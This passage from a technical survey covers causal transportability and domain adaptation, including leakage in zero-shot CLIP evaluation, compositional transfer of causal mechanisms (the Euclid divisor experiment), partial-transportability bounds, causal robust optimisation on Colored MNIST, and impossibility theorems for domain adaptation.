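Even before CLIP, pretraining made it hard to say which classes were unseen. Researchers often extract image features with a neural network pretrained on a larger dataset. Xian and colleagues argue that this breaks the zero-shot premise if the larger dataset includes the test classes, because extracting features is part of training. They argue that tuning a method's settings on the test classes also breaks it, and recommend tuning on held-out training classes instead. They warn that some published results are flawed for reasons like these.

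ImageNet, the dataset most often used for pretraining, includes zebras among its thousand classes. A network pretrained on it was trained on labelled photographs of zebras, and may represent them in a way that makes them easy to separate from donkeys, even if the later zero-shot stage never uses a zebra. Chao and colleagues took all their features from a network trained on these classes, so their figures for unseen animals may be too high. The fall to 2.4% is more striking because it happened despite any such advantage.

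The possibility that supposedly unseen classes appeared in training affects CLIP's whole method. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and captions from the web, which are bound to include most everyday objects. If CLIP classifies photographs of zebras correctly, it may have learned about stripes and horse-like bodies from other animals and combined them, or it may have learned from thousands of captioned zebras much like the ones in the test. The second explanation is ordinary learning with good overlap between training and test data, and it requires no transfer between classes.

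Accuracy across datasets does not settle the matter. Song and colleagues tested CLIP on VLCS, a benchmark of four photo collections covering everyday categories such as dogs and cars. They compared zero-shot prediction with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors for labelled examples from the three collections not used for testing.

| Method | Caltech101 | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 | Average |
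|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 99.9% | 70.1% | 73.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| Labels from the other three collections | 93.7% | 65.4% | 76.4% | 79.1% | 78.7% |

Using class names alone was more accurate on three of the four collections, so labelled source data did not generally help. The categories are so common that CLIP must have trained on many examples of each, so this tests transfer to new collections rather than to new classes.

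Song and colleagues attribute the uneven accuracy to features that vary between domains. In their causal model, some hidden factors behind an image depend on the domain and others do not. They prove that a predictor restricted to the stable factors has the same risk in every domain, and that CLIP's training does not ensure that the model isolates those factors. The figures are compatible with this account, but they could also arise if some collections were harder or had less reliable labels. Both methods did worst on LabelMe, which fits that simpler explanation.

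Researchers have to change the training data to separate transfer from familiarity. Removing only near-copies of the test images shows how much accuracy depends on training with almost identical pictures. Removing every image and caption that involves zebras, then retraining the model and giving it a description, tests whether it can recognise the class from its attributes. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, because in the first it can still learn what zebras look like from the remaining images. For language models, the corresponding steps are removing copies of the test questions and removing all examples of the task.

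## Predicting in a target by combining mechanisms from sources

A learner can combine causal mechanisms from different sources, as in the earlier formula for the clinic, much as an attribute-based classifier combines detectors learned from different animals. In *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, Bareinboim and Pearl give a general condition for when data from several domains determine a causal effect in a target, and prove that an existing algorithm for finding a formula for that effect is complete.

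In the clinic example, each mechanism set the same variable in both places and took the same inputs. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim drop both requirements, so a target mechanism can match a source mechanism that takes different inputs or sets a different variable.

### The same mechanism with different inputs

In their first example, three inputs and a label are all digits from 0 to 9:

- Source: Y := X1 − X2 + U_Y (mod 10)
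- Target: Y := X3 − X2 + U_Y (mod 10)

Here "mod 10" means results wrap round, so −2 becomes 8. The noise U_Y is 0 with probability 0.91 and takes each of the other nine values with probability 0.01. Something similar could happen if a hospital's software recorded a patient's wait as the date of surgery minus the date of referral, while a clinic's software used the date of the first appointment instead of the date of surgery.

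When X1 = 7, X2 = 4 and X3 = 6, the most likely label is 3 in the source and 2 in the target. A predictor trained on all three inputs in the source gives the correct target answer a probability of only 1%. If the inputs are independent and every digit is equally likely, this predictor has a target risk of 4.15, compared with 2.30 for a predictor that gives every digit the same probability and 0.50 for the best possible predictor.

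Searching for an invariant set of features does not help. With the same input distribution, the possible sets give these results:

| Features used | Most likely label in the source | Most likely label in the target |
|---|---|---|
| None, any one input, or X1 and X3 | all digits equally likely | all digits equally likely |
| X1 and X2 | X1 − X2 | all digits equally likely |
| X2 and X3 | all digits equally likely | X3 − X2 |
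| All three | X1 − X2 | X3 − X2 |

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's statement that no set of inputs gives Y the same distribution in both domains is not quite right for this input distribution. The sets in the first row do, but they contain no information about Y. If some digits are more common than others, even these sets usually give Y different distributions in the two domains. For instance, the overall distribution of Y differs if X1 tends to be small and X3 tends to be large.

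The solution is to name the inputs by their role in the mechanism. Let R1 be the number that the mechanism subtracts from and R2 the number that it subtracts. In the source, R1 is X1 and R2 is X2. In the target, R1 is X3 and R2 is X2. For any digits a and b,

P_T(y | X3 = a, X2 = b) = P_S(y | X1 = a, X2 = b),

because both sides equal the probability that a − b + U_Y is y. The learner therefore fits one predictor of Y from R1 and R2 on the source data and gives it X3 and X2 in the target. In the case above, it relies on source examples with X1 = 6 and X2 = 4, whose label is 2 in 91% of cases. The order matters, since entering 4 and 6 instead would give 8.

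Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call this module transportability, meaning that the target predictor is a single source mechanism, possibly with its inputs rearranged. The excess risk is of order k/(ε²N), as in the case with one input, but k is now the number of combinations of values of the label and its direct causes. Here k is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for a predictor that uses all three inputs.

The overlap condition also changes. Each pair of values that X3 and X2 take in the target must occur as a pair of values of X1 and X2 in the source. If X1 never exceeds 5 in the source, the learner has no example of 6 − 4, even if X3 takes every value in the source.

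### A divisor built from simpler steps

A target mechanism may be absent from the source but still be a chain of mechanisms that are present there. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give the example of the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two numbers (3 for 6 and 9). No source mechanism computes it directly, but some compute maximums, minimums and remainders, which can be chained to produce it.

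Euclid's algorithm computes the divisor from these three operations. It relies on the fact that replacing the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller one leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged. Each round finds the maximum and the minimum, divides the first by the second, and passes the minimum and the remainder to the next round. In the version that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested, there are five rounds, and the answer is the maximum of the last two numbers. For 5 and 8, the steps are:

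| Round | Numbers received | Maximum | Minimum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5, 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two numbers are 0 and 1, so the answer is 1. Round 5 divides by zero, and by the model's convention the remainder is then the number being divided. This preserves the answer when a pair needs fewer than five rounds. Subtraction could replace the remainder, but the chain would be longer. For 9 and 1, reaching zero would take nine subtractions instead of one division.

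### The discrepancy oracle

A discrepancy set compares each variable with the same variable in another domain, so it cannot represent that the target's fourth step works like the source's ninth. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim therefore introduce a discrepancy oracle, Δ(i, i′), which compares any position i in the target with any position i′ in the source. It is 0 if they have the same function and the same noise distribution, and 1 otherwise. With several sources, the oracle also specifies which source the position belongs to.

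In computer science, an "oracle" is something that answers questions without showing how. Here the analyst has to supply the answers. Wrongly answering 0 brings unrelated data into the estimate, while wrongly answering 1 only wastes useful data.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call the target's ordered list of mechanisms a circuit. A prediction is circuit-transportable if the source distribution, the two causal diagrams and the oracle determine it uniquely. The diagrams are needed because the oracle shows which steps are alike but not which earlier values each step uses.

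### From matches to a prediction

The following example of the procedure is simplified from one that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim gave in 2025. All values are digits, all arithmetic is mod 10, and each computed position has the same noise as in the subtraction example.

- Source: V1 and V2 are random digits, V3 := V1 + V2 + noise, V4 := 2·V3 + noise
- Target: V1 is a random digit, V2 := 2·V1 + noise, V3 := V1 + V2 + noise

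The task is to predict V3 from V1 in the target. V3 is usually three times V1, but nothing in the source triples a number. The procedure has five steps:

1. *Find the matches.* Position 2 in the target doubles its input, as position 4 does in the source, so Δ(2, 4) = 0. Position 3 adds in both domains, so Δ(3, 3) = 0.
2. *Pool the data.* For doubling, take V3 and V4 from every source sequence and rename them "input" and "output". For addition, do the same with V1, V2 and V3. If several source positions match, combine their data, and add any examples from the target.
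3. *Fit each conditional distribution.* This gives one estimate for doubling, P_double(output | input), and one for addition, P_add(output | first input, second input).
4. *Multiply.* The probability of a particular V2 and V3 given V1 is P_double(v2 | v1) · P_add(v3 | v1, v2).
5. *Sum out the intermediate variables.* V2 is not part of the question, so add up the products over its ten possible values.

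Suppose V1 = 4. The most likely path goes through V2 = 8 to V3 = 2, with probability 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.828. V3 can also be 2 if V2 is wrong and a second error cancels the first. There are nine such paths, each with probability 0.01 × 0.01, so the total probability that V3 = 2 is 0.829.

In general, if the first M positions are the inputs, position T is the label and pa_i are the values that position i uses,

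P_T(v_T | v_1, …, v_M) = Σ Π_i P_T(v_i | pa_i),

where the product runs over all positions after the inputs and the sum over all values of the positions between the inputs and the label. The product is valid only if no hidden factor affects more than one position.

For the divisor, 15 positions lie between the inputs and the label, so a direct sum would have 10^15 terms. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim instead ran the fitted steps forward 200 times for each test case, drawing each value at random from its estimated distribution.

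### How the errors add up

Under the logarithmic loss, the excess risk of predicting the final label is at most the sum of the excess risks of the steps. That sum equals the excess risk of predicting the whole sequence, and predicting only the final label cannot have a higher excess risk because it discards part of the sequence.

Let m be the number of target steps with a match in the source and u the number without one. Let k now be the largest number of combinations of inputs and output for any step. For steps with two inputs and ten possible values, k is 10³ = 1,000. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim bound the excess risk by a quantity of order

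m·k/(ε²N) + u·k/(εn).

Each matched step adds to the first term, which shrinks as the source sample size N grows, while each unmatched step adds to the second, which depends on n, the number of target examples. If every step is matched, the second term disappears and the prediction needs no target data. The source makes no difference when no steps are matched. With 50,000 source examples and 100 target examples, an unmatched step has at most 1/500 as much data as a matched one, so a single missing mechanism can account for most of the error.

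Suppose the source computed maximums and minimums but no remainders. Eleven of the divisor's 16 steps would have a match and five would not, so the second term would be 5,000/(εn). Learning the divisor directly from target examples requires a table of only 100 input pairs and ten answers, for a bound of order 1,000/(εn). The partial match therefore gives no better guarantee than ignoring the source. The 5,000/(εn) term counts the five remainder steps separately, but even a learner that knew they were alike and pooled them would need target data for a table of 1,000 entries.

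Partial matches are more useful when the label depends on many inputs but each step uses few. With five input digits, the direct table would have a million entries, while five missing two-input steps would need only 5,000 in total. However, a missing step can be learned this way only if the target examples include its inputs and output. Examples with only the original inputs and the final label are enough only for learning the whole prediction directly.

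### The divisor experiment

To test composition on a real algorithm, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim built a source of sequences with 15 positions. Three positions held random digits, and each of the other twelve applied one of nine operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, minimum, maximum, remainder, copying, adding one and subtracting one. The minimum, maximum and remainder each appeared twice, with different inputs. No position computed a greatest common divisor. They drew 50,000 sequences from the source and up to 5,000 from the target, where the task was to predict the final number from the first two.

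Each operation had a 10% chance of producing a random digit instead of its result. A random digit is sometimes right by luck, so each step is correct 91% of the time, and all 16 steps are correct only about 22% of the time. Even the best predictor can therefore improve only modestly on the loss of 2.30 from uniform guessing. According to the paper's appendix, the final label is exact at least 90% of the time, but a label that reliable would allow a loss of about 0.5, and the reported losses are around 2.0.

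They compared several methods:

- The fully informed method received both diagrams and the oracle and followed the procedure above.
- A second compositional method received neither, and used target labels to choose among candidate structures.
- Target-only learning ignored the source.
- Two versions of ERM trained on source and target data together, one with a record of which domain each sequence came from and one without.

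The second compositional method came close to the fully informed one with about 20 target examples. Target-only learning was still catching up at 5,000 examples, with its loss approaching 2.01. Both versions of ERM on the combined data levelled off at a higher loss than the compositional methods.

Because the labels are so noisy, the loss understates the practical difference. With 1,000 target examples, the most likely answer was the exact divisor about 99% of the time for the second compositional method and 74% for target-only learning. A thousand examples contain each of the 100 possible input pairs only about ten times, so random errors can easily make a wrong answer more common than the right one. The compositional method learns what a remainder is from two source positions with 50,000 examples each.

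The result shows that composition can greatly reduce the target data needed when every step has a match in the source. The test is otherwise easy, since there are only 100 possible questions and the source contains all the necessary operations. The exact set-up is also somewhat unclear. The appendix gives 26 matches between target and source positions, which fits four rounds of Euclid's algorithm instead of five. Four rounds would be enough for any pair of digits, so this probably does not affect the conclusion.

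In a separate experiment with randomly generated circuits, the compositional methods kept their advantage on longer chains. With 100 target examples, their loss was 0.6 to 1.0 lower than that of target-only learning and pooled ERM for circuits of 4 to 64 positions.

### What has to be known, and what has to overlap

The fully informed method depends heavily on the oracle being correct. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested this on random circuits, again with 100 target examples, by reversing a growing share of the oracle's entries. The loss rose steadily from about 0.74 with a correct oracle to 2.85 with every entry reversed. Relying on a bad oracle can therefore be worse than giving every digit the same probability, which requires no data.

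Few real problems have a reliable oracle. An analyst might have one for a computer program or a physical simulation, where someone wrote down each step. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim did not test their method on the standard language benchmarks for composition because, they note, the true causal graph behind a sentence is itself a research question. They suggest that a large language model could propose the diagrams and matches, but leave this for future work.

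The theory also covers only variables with a limited number of values, so continuous variables would need different mathematics. Even within that limit, the tables grow quickly as the number of values increases. With 50 possible values per variable instead of ten, a step with two inputs has 125,000 combinations of inputs and output, so 50,000 source examples leave most of them empty.

Strict rules, such as a grammar in which one word can never follow another, violate the requirement that every combination of values have a probability above ε. This matters for composition because a chain can give a step inputs that the step never received in the source. Round 5 of the divisor example requires the remainder of 1 divided by 0, and a learner whose source included no division by zero would have no basis for an answer.

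*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) examines this problem in language models. Its theory separates learning modules from recombining them, because a new problem may require combinations of familiar modules that training never covered. Recombination is guaranteed if, wherever modules meet, the training data shows that some value is compatible with all of them. In the experiments, when a skill was missing from the training data, adding examples of that skill alone was not enough for deep compositions. The models also needed examples that combined it with other skills. This suggests that a model that has learned each mechanism may still be unable to chain them, whereas the procedure of Jalaldoust and Bareinboim chains them explicitly.

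Success on new combinations can also be hard to interpret. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies tasks made of a sequence of simple operations and concludes that many positive results for models that produce the final output directly may be artefacts of benchmark design. One difficulty is that different sequences can be equivalent. A model that has learned to add 1 and then 2 has seen every answer it needs for adding 2 and then 1, even if that order never appeared in training. A convincing test therefore needs combinations that compute something new, as the divisor does.

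## When a shared mechanism is not enough: hidden and unmeasured causes

Most of the guarantees so far assume that no hidden factor affects both the features and the label. If one does, P(y | x) can differ between two domains even if the label has the same mechanism in both and every input occurs in both.

### The same mechanism, a different prediction

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show this with two binary variables:

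- X := U_X ⊕ U_XY
- Y := (X ⊕ U_XY) ⊕ U_Y

The sign ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The hidden factor U_XY affects both X and Y. In both domains, U_XY is 1 with probability 0.95 and U_Y is 1 with probability 0.05. Only U_X differs between the domains. It is 1 with probability 0.2 in the source and 0.9 in the target. The discrepancy set is therefore {X}, and the two domains share the mechanism of Y.

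Suppose the example describes two drugs, 0 and 1, that treat the same illness, and each patient's genes make one of them the right choice. U_XY is the right drug, which is drug 1 for 95% of patients, and X is the drug the patient takes. Doctors order a genetic test before prescribing, but the learner's data don't include the result. U_X is 1 if the doctor prescribes the wrong drug. Y is 1 if the treatment fails, which happens to 95% of patients on the wrong drug and 5% on the right one.

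Doctors at a hospital (the source) choose the wrong drug for 20% of patients. At a clinic (the target), the laboratory often prints the test result the wrong way round, so doctors choose the wrong drug for 90%. Out of 1,000 patients in each place, these are the ones who take drug 1:

| | Hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for whom drug 1 is right | 760 | 95 |
| Patients for whom drug 1 is wrong | 10 | 45 |
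| Treatment failures | 47.5 out of 770 | 47.5 out of 140 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 0.06 | 0.34 |

Each drug works exactly as before in each kind of patient. The difference is how much we can infer about a patient's genes from the prescription. At the hospital, 99% of patients on drug 1 are on the right drug, compared with 68% at the clinic. For drug 0, the failure rate rises from 79% to 94%.

The derivation for a single input fails at its second step, which replaced P(u | x) with P(u), because the noise of Y includes U_XY, which is not independent of X. In the selection diagram, X is a collider on the path S → X ← U_XY → Y, so using X as a feature opens the path. More hospital records would not help, because even a predictor that had learned the hospital's failure rates perfectly would have an excess risk of 0.128 at the clinic.

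The full example adds a second source, another hospital where doctors make the same prescribing errors. It shares the clinic's mechanism for X but not its mechanism for Y. Its data do not solve the problem either, because the formula requires how common each genetic type is among the patients on each drug, and neither hospital records this. In the earlier example with smoking and a breathing test, each part of the formula could come from one hospital or the other.

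### Bounding what the sources cannot determine

A target quantity is partially transportable if the source data and the causal assumptions confine it to a range. Jalaldoust and colleagues developed a general way to calculate the upper end of that range, such as the highest error a given predictor could have in the target domain. This is the maximum over all causal models that fit the selection diagram and reproduce the source data.

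The hidden noise could take any form, so there are infinitely many such models. But if the variables are discrete, all that matters about the noise of Y is how it makes Y respond to each value of its causes. With one binary cause, there are only four response types. In the story, a patient's treatment could fail on either drug, on neither, only on drug 1 or only on drug 0. The calculation then has four steps:

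1. For each domain, introduce an unknown probability for every combination of response types. In the story, this means every pairing of a drug with one of the four types above.
2. Require each source's probabilities to reproduce that source's data.
3. Wherever two domains share a variable's mechanism, require that variable's response types to be equally common in both.
4. Find the probabilities that make the target quantity as large as possible.

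Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the result is tight, meaning some compatible model reaches it. Minimising in the last step instead gives the lower end of the range.

In the story, 4.75% of the first hospital's patients took drug 1 and had a treatment failure. Another 23% took drug 0, and nobody knows how they would have fared on drug 1. So drug 1 would fail for between 4.75% and 27.75% of the hospital's patients. The same limits apply at the clinic, because it shares the mechanism of Y. We know from the second hospital that 14% of the clinic's patients take drug 1. The drug could fail for all of them or for none, so the clinic's failure rate on drug 1 could be anything from 0% to 100%.

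That bound is useless, but a different prescribing pattern would make it informative. If 90% of the clinic's patients took drug 1, its failure rate could be at most 27.75/90, or 31%, because too few patients would fail on it to push the rate higher.

The number of response types grows quickly with the number of causes. A binary variable with two binary causes has 16, and one with four has 65,536. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore replace the response types with neural networks, one for each variable, which take the variable's causes and random noise as inputs. Networks for a shared mechanism have the same weights in both domains. Training fits the source networks to the source data and adjusts the free parts of the target networks to raise the predictor's error. If part of the target distribution is transportable, the method estimates that part directly from the sources and keeps it fixed.

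Such a search can stop short of the true maximum, which makes the bound too optimistic. This seems to have happened in the paper's version of the drug example. Jalaldoust and colleagues consider the rule that Y is the opposite of X, so that treatment fails on drug 0 and works on drug 1. They report a worst-case error of 18%, but their constraints allow about 96%. For instance, the first hospital's data fit a population in which treatment works for 72.25% of patients whichever drug they take, fails for 18.25% whichever drug they take, and fails only on drug 1 for the other 9.5%. If the 14% of patients who take drug 1 at the clinic all come from the 18.25%, the rule is right only for the remaining 4.25%, who take drug 0.

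### Choosing the predictor with the best worst case

When the target could be any of several distributions, one cautious choice is the predictor whose highest possible risk is lowest. In the clinic where 90% of patients get drug 1, the failure rate on it is between 0% and 31%. Under logarithmic loss, the cautious prediction for those patients is 31%, the end of the range nearest to 50%. Its average loss is at most 0.62, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50%. If the range were 0% to 100%, the cautious prediction would be 50%, which requires no data.

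For more complicated predictors, Jalaldoust and colleagues propose causal robust optimisation, which alternates between searching for a difficult target and retraining:

1. Start with any predictor.
2. Search the compatible targets for the one where this predictor does worst.
3. Generate data from that target and add them to a collection.
4. Retrain the predictor to minimise its highest error over the whole collection.
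5. Repeat until a new target is hardly worse than those already in the collection.

If the source data are unlimited and the search always reaches the maximum, the resulting predictor has the lowest possible worst-case risk. In the earlier example with ten causes, the procedure chose the predictor that copies Z, the stable effect of the label, over the one that relies on the unstable feature W. The search had found a compatible target on which the predictor using W had an error of 90%.

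A larger test used Colored MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built to show how predictors rely on misleading features. Each image shows a handwritten digit in red or green. The label is 0 for digits from 0 to 4 and 1 for digits from 5 to 9, except that a random quarter of the labels are reversed. A predictor that uses only the digit's shape can therefore be right at most about 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label better in the two sources, matching it in 90% of images in one and 80% in the other. In the target, colour may have any relationship to the label.

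The digit's shape affects both the label and the coloured image, so it acts as a hidden common cause if the learner sees only the coloured image. But the only part of the target distribution that can change is how often each label goes with each colour. Jalaldoust and colleagues trained a neural network on the source images to generate a picture for any combination of label and colour, and searched only over the colour rule. They compared the worst-case errors of four training methods:

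| Training method | Worst-case error in the target |
|---|---|
| ERM | 95% |
| Lowest worst error across the sources (group DRO) | 90% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 65% |
| Causal robust optimisation | 25% |

The first three methods did worse than random guessing, which would be wrong 50% of the time. Causal robust optimisation reached the lowest error that the reversed labels allow. Its first difficult target paired green with label 1, and the retrained predictor relied on that link. The next target paired red with label 1, so a predictor that had to do well on both could no longer use colour. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because only their method received the selection diagram, which showed that the colour rule might change.

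### Why bounds matter less as target labels accumulate

Labelled target examples soon make a bound redundant. Suppose that at the clinic where 90% of patients get drug 1, the true failure rate on that drug is 20%. After ten patients with known outcomes, a 95% confidence interval extends about 25 percentage points above the estimate, so it helps to know that the rate cannot exceed 31%. After 100 patients, the interval runs from roughly 12% to 28%, so the 31% bound no longer adds anything.

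Jalaldoust and Bareinboim make this argument for whole distributions. The source data and the diagram imply only that the target distribution belongs to a set of compatible distributions. If the target distribution is not on the edge of that set, enough target data will narrow the possibilities to a smaller region inside it. In their simulation, restricting target-only learning to the compatible set clearly reduced the risk when target data were scarce, but this advantage disappeared as the sample grew.

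More source data cannot restore the advantage. Even with a million hospital records, the upper bound would still be 31%, because no record includes how the patient would have fared on the other drug. In the transportable case, by contrast, more source data keep improving the estimate of P_T(y | x) itself.

### Inferring the hidden cause

Causal robust optimisation, in its original form, requires a selection diagram, which analysts rarely have for photographs. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, replace it with a general assumption: a hidden variable U affects both the input and the label, and the label's mechanism is the same everywhere. They split the prediction in each domain into two parts:

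P(y | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) · P(y | x, u).

The first factor, which they call abduction, infers the hidden cause from the input. It may differ between domains. The second, called deduction, predicts the label from the input and the hidden cause, and is the same in every domain. For patients on drug 1, the sums are:

- Hospital: 0.987 × 0.05 + 0.013 × 0.95 = 0.06
- Clinic: 0.679 × 0.05 + 0.321 × 0.95 = 0.34

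The source data determine only the total of 0.06. An even split between patients with failure rates of 2% and 10% would give the same total but imply that the failure rate in any other clinic lies between 2% and 10%. Under the true split, that rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The two factors are "entangled", meaning that changing one requires a matching change in the other to preserve the total. The method searches over combinations that fit the sources, holds the deduction part fixed, and varies the abduction part to create possible targets.

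To do this for images, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim start from a neural network that has already learned to convert an image into a vector w. They assume that simple linear functions of w are enough for both parts. A matrix A_S gives the scores for inferring the hidden cause in a source, A_T does so in the target, and D gives the scores for predicting the label in every domain. A "transplant" then turns a source vector into a target vector:

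w′ = w + L(A_Sᵀ − A_Tᵀ)w, where A_SᵀL = A_TᵀL = I and DᵀL = 0.

Here I is the identity matrix. Multiplying w′ by Dᵀ gives Dᵀw, so the deduction part does not change. Multiplying w′ by A_Tᵀ gives A_Sᵀw, so w′ supports the same inference about the hidden cause in the target as w did in the source. The label therefore has the same distribution given w in the source as given w′ in the target, and a source example can keep its label when w′ replaces w. Different choices of A_T and L produce different artificial target datasets, and causal robust optimisation can train on them as before.

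Jalaldoust and Bareinboim compared this method with 14 existing ones on three image benchmarks. They took the existing methods' results from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's standard test suite, and followed its procedure of holding out one domain at a time and never using that domain's labels to select a model.

| Target | ERM | Best of the 14 existing methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
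| Colored MNIST, colour matches label in 90% of images | 71.7% | 82.0% | 72.1% |
| Colored MNIST, colour matches label in 80% | 72.9% | 76.5% | 72.4% |
| Colored MNIST, colour matches label in 10% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 76.0% |
| PACS, average of four targets | 85.5% | 86.3% | 84.6% |
| OfficeHome, average of four targets | 66.5% | 68.7% | 69.3% |

The third row is the difficult case because both sources link colour to the label in the same direction and the target reverses the link. The existing methods relied on colour and were wrong about 90% of the time, while the new method was about as accurate as is possible from the digit's shape alone. In the first two rows, one of the sources already has the reversed link, so ordinary training also discourages reliance on colour.

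The advantage is much smaller on the other two benchmarks. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, the new method was slightly less accurate than ERM, though the difference is within the variation between runs. On OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles, the new method had the highest average accuracy and clearly beat ERM, but its lead of 0.6 points over the next best method is also within that variation.

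Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that the label's mechanism changes across domains in PACS, because an outline that looks like one thing in a sketch may look like another in a photograph. Colored MNIST was built to have a shared mechanism, so success on it shows that the method can exploit one, but not how often real image collections have one.

The guarantee of the lowest worst-case risk also depends on several further assumptions:

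- The model's version of the hidden variable must capture everything about it that matters for the label. If treatment also depended on kidney function but the model represented only genes, the failure rate for a given drug and genetic type could differ between clinics.
- The linear functions must describe both parts exactly.
- Every vector that occurs in one domain must have a transplanted counterpart that occurs in each of the others, including the target. This resembles overlap, and Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call it the condition that carries most of the weight. Training can encourage it between sources, but nobody can check it for an unseen target. If each counterpart is only within a distance ε of a vector that does occur, the worst-case risk increases by at most a constant times ε.
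- There must be unlimited source data, and every search must reach its true optimum.

The experiments suggest that the method can work even when the theory does not strictly apply. According to the paper, a transplant with r hidden types and K sources needs vectors with at least (K + 2)·r entries. On Colored MNIST, with two sources and 128 entries, this limits r to 32. Accuracy on the reversed target did not collapse until r exceeded 113, so the theory may not fully explain the method's success.

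Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also checked whether the assumptions can all hold at once in a dataset built to satisfy them. They had a Claude model answer 680 moral dilemmas while following one of 27 sets of values, and created three domains with different mixes of those values. Splitting the prediction into two parts was between zero and about five percentage points less accurate than predicting the answer directly. They describe this as a test of the estimation procedure, not as evidence that real data satisfy the assumptions.

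### A cause that only the target measures

Sometimes a cause of the label is missing from the source but recorded in the target. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, give the example of two medical laboratories. Laboratory A records lifestyle (X1), a blood test (X2) and a disease outcome (Y). Laboratory B records the same blood test and genomic data (X3), and wants to predict the outcome, which it does not record. The same mechanism produces the outcome at both laboratories, and its causes have the same distributions, but neither dataset contains both X3 and Y.

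X3 is independent of the other causes, so leaving it out does not create the problem in the drug example. Laboratory A can correctly predict the average outcome from lifestyle and the blood test, but its predictor provides no direct information about the effect of X3. Guo and colleagues prove that even a perfect predictor from laboratory A is compatible with infinitely many predictors for laboratory B.

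The errors of laboratory A's predictor contain the missing information. If a higher genomic score makes the disease more severe, people with high scores will be sicker than predicted. When the scores are skewed, with a few very high values, the errors will be skewed too, and more strongly where the score has a larger effect. If the effect of X3 is linear and the remaining noise is symmetric,

average of (error)³ = (effect of X3)³ × average of (X3 − its mean)³.

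Laboratory A can calculate the left side for each combination of X1 and X2, and laboratory B can calculate the last average. If that average is 2, and the average cubed error is 16 for people with one blood result and 54 for people with another, then dividing by 2 gives cubed effects of 8 and 27. One extra point on the genomic score therefore raises severity by 2 in the first group and 3 in the second. Laboratory B adds this effect to laboratory A's prediction, averaging over lifestyle because it has no lifestyle data. If the scores were symmetric around their mean, both sides would be zero and the effect could not be calculated this way.

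Guo and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 10,000 source examples. When the causes interacted in pairs, its mean squared error was 0.31, close to the 0.26 of a predictor trained on plentiful labelled target data. A predictor using only the shared variable had an error of 0.80. The method did worse when the outcome depended on the square of X3 in a more complex way, with an error of 0.67 compared with 0.18. In another test, it beat a predictor trained on labelled target data until that predictor had about 100 examples. Guo and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and do not claim it is robust enough for real medical data.

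## When no source has the target's mechanism

In the cases so far, the target's label came from a mechanism in some source or from a chain of source mechanisms. If the label has a new mechanism in the target, source data cannot determine the right predictions, even with perfect overlap and no hidden causes. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim conclude that no transport is possible when the label's mechanism in the target differs from its mechanism in every source. The learner then needs labelled target examples or an assumption about how far the mechanism has changed.

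### Two targets with the same source data

In the first section's example, Y was a fair coin toss in the source, regardless of X, but equalled X nine times out of ten in the target. In a second possible target, Y is the opposite of X nine times out of ten. The source data fit both targets equally well. The table shows the target risk of three predictors, each of which gives Y = X the same probability for both values of X.

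| Probability given to Y = X | Risk if Y usually equals X | Risk if Y is usually the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| 50% (the source predictor) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.08 | 0.33 |

No learner can achieve a risk below 0.69 in both targets. If a learner assigns probability q to Y = X, its average risk over the two targets is −½ ln[q(1 − q)], which has its minimum, 0.69, at q = ½. Unlabelled target inputs do not help, because X can have the same distribution in both targets.

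Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved more general results for learners that have labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. They examined three assumptions:

- The inputs have similar distributions in the two domains.
- Some classifier in the family under consideration has a low error in both domains.
- P(Y | X) is the same in both domains (covariate shift).

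If either of the first two assumptions fails, the remaining ones do not guarantee success. In the coin-toss example, the first assumption can hold perfectly while the other two fail. Ben David and colleagues also found pairs of tasks with the same training data where reweighting the source examples to match the target inputs greatly improves predictions in one task and ruins them in the other.

Another common approach is to make the inputs look alike. In domain-adversarial training, a neural network learns features that are useful for the source task but do not reveal which domain an input came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that matching the inputs this way cannot create labels that the source has no information about.

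Even strong assumptions may not be enough if data are limited. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed that the amount of data a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Suppose the source has a million equally common inputs, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0, in no particular pattern. The target contains only one of these halves, with the same labels. One of the rules "always 1" and "always 0" is perfect there, but the learner can find out which only if a target input also appears among its labelled source examples. With 100 source examples and 100 target inputs, the expected number of matches is 0.01. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that the VC dimension alone cannot determine how much data is enough, since the problem arises even with two constant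 rules, which are about the simplest family possible.

### The cost of mistaken transfer

Negative transfer occurs when using source data gives worse target predictions than learning from target data alone. How much worse depends on whether the source is merely uninformative or contradicts the target.

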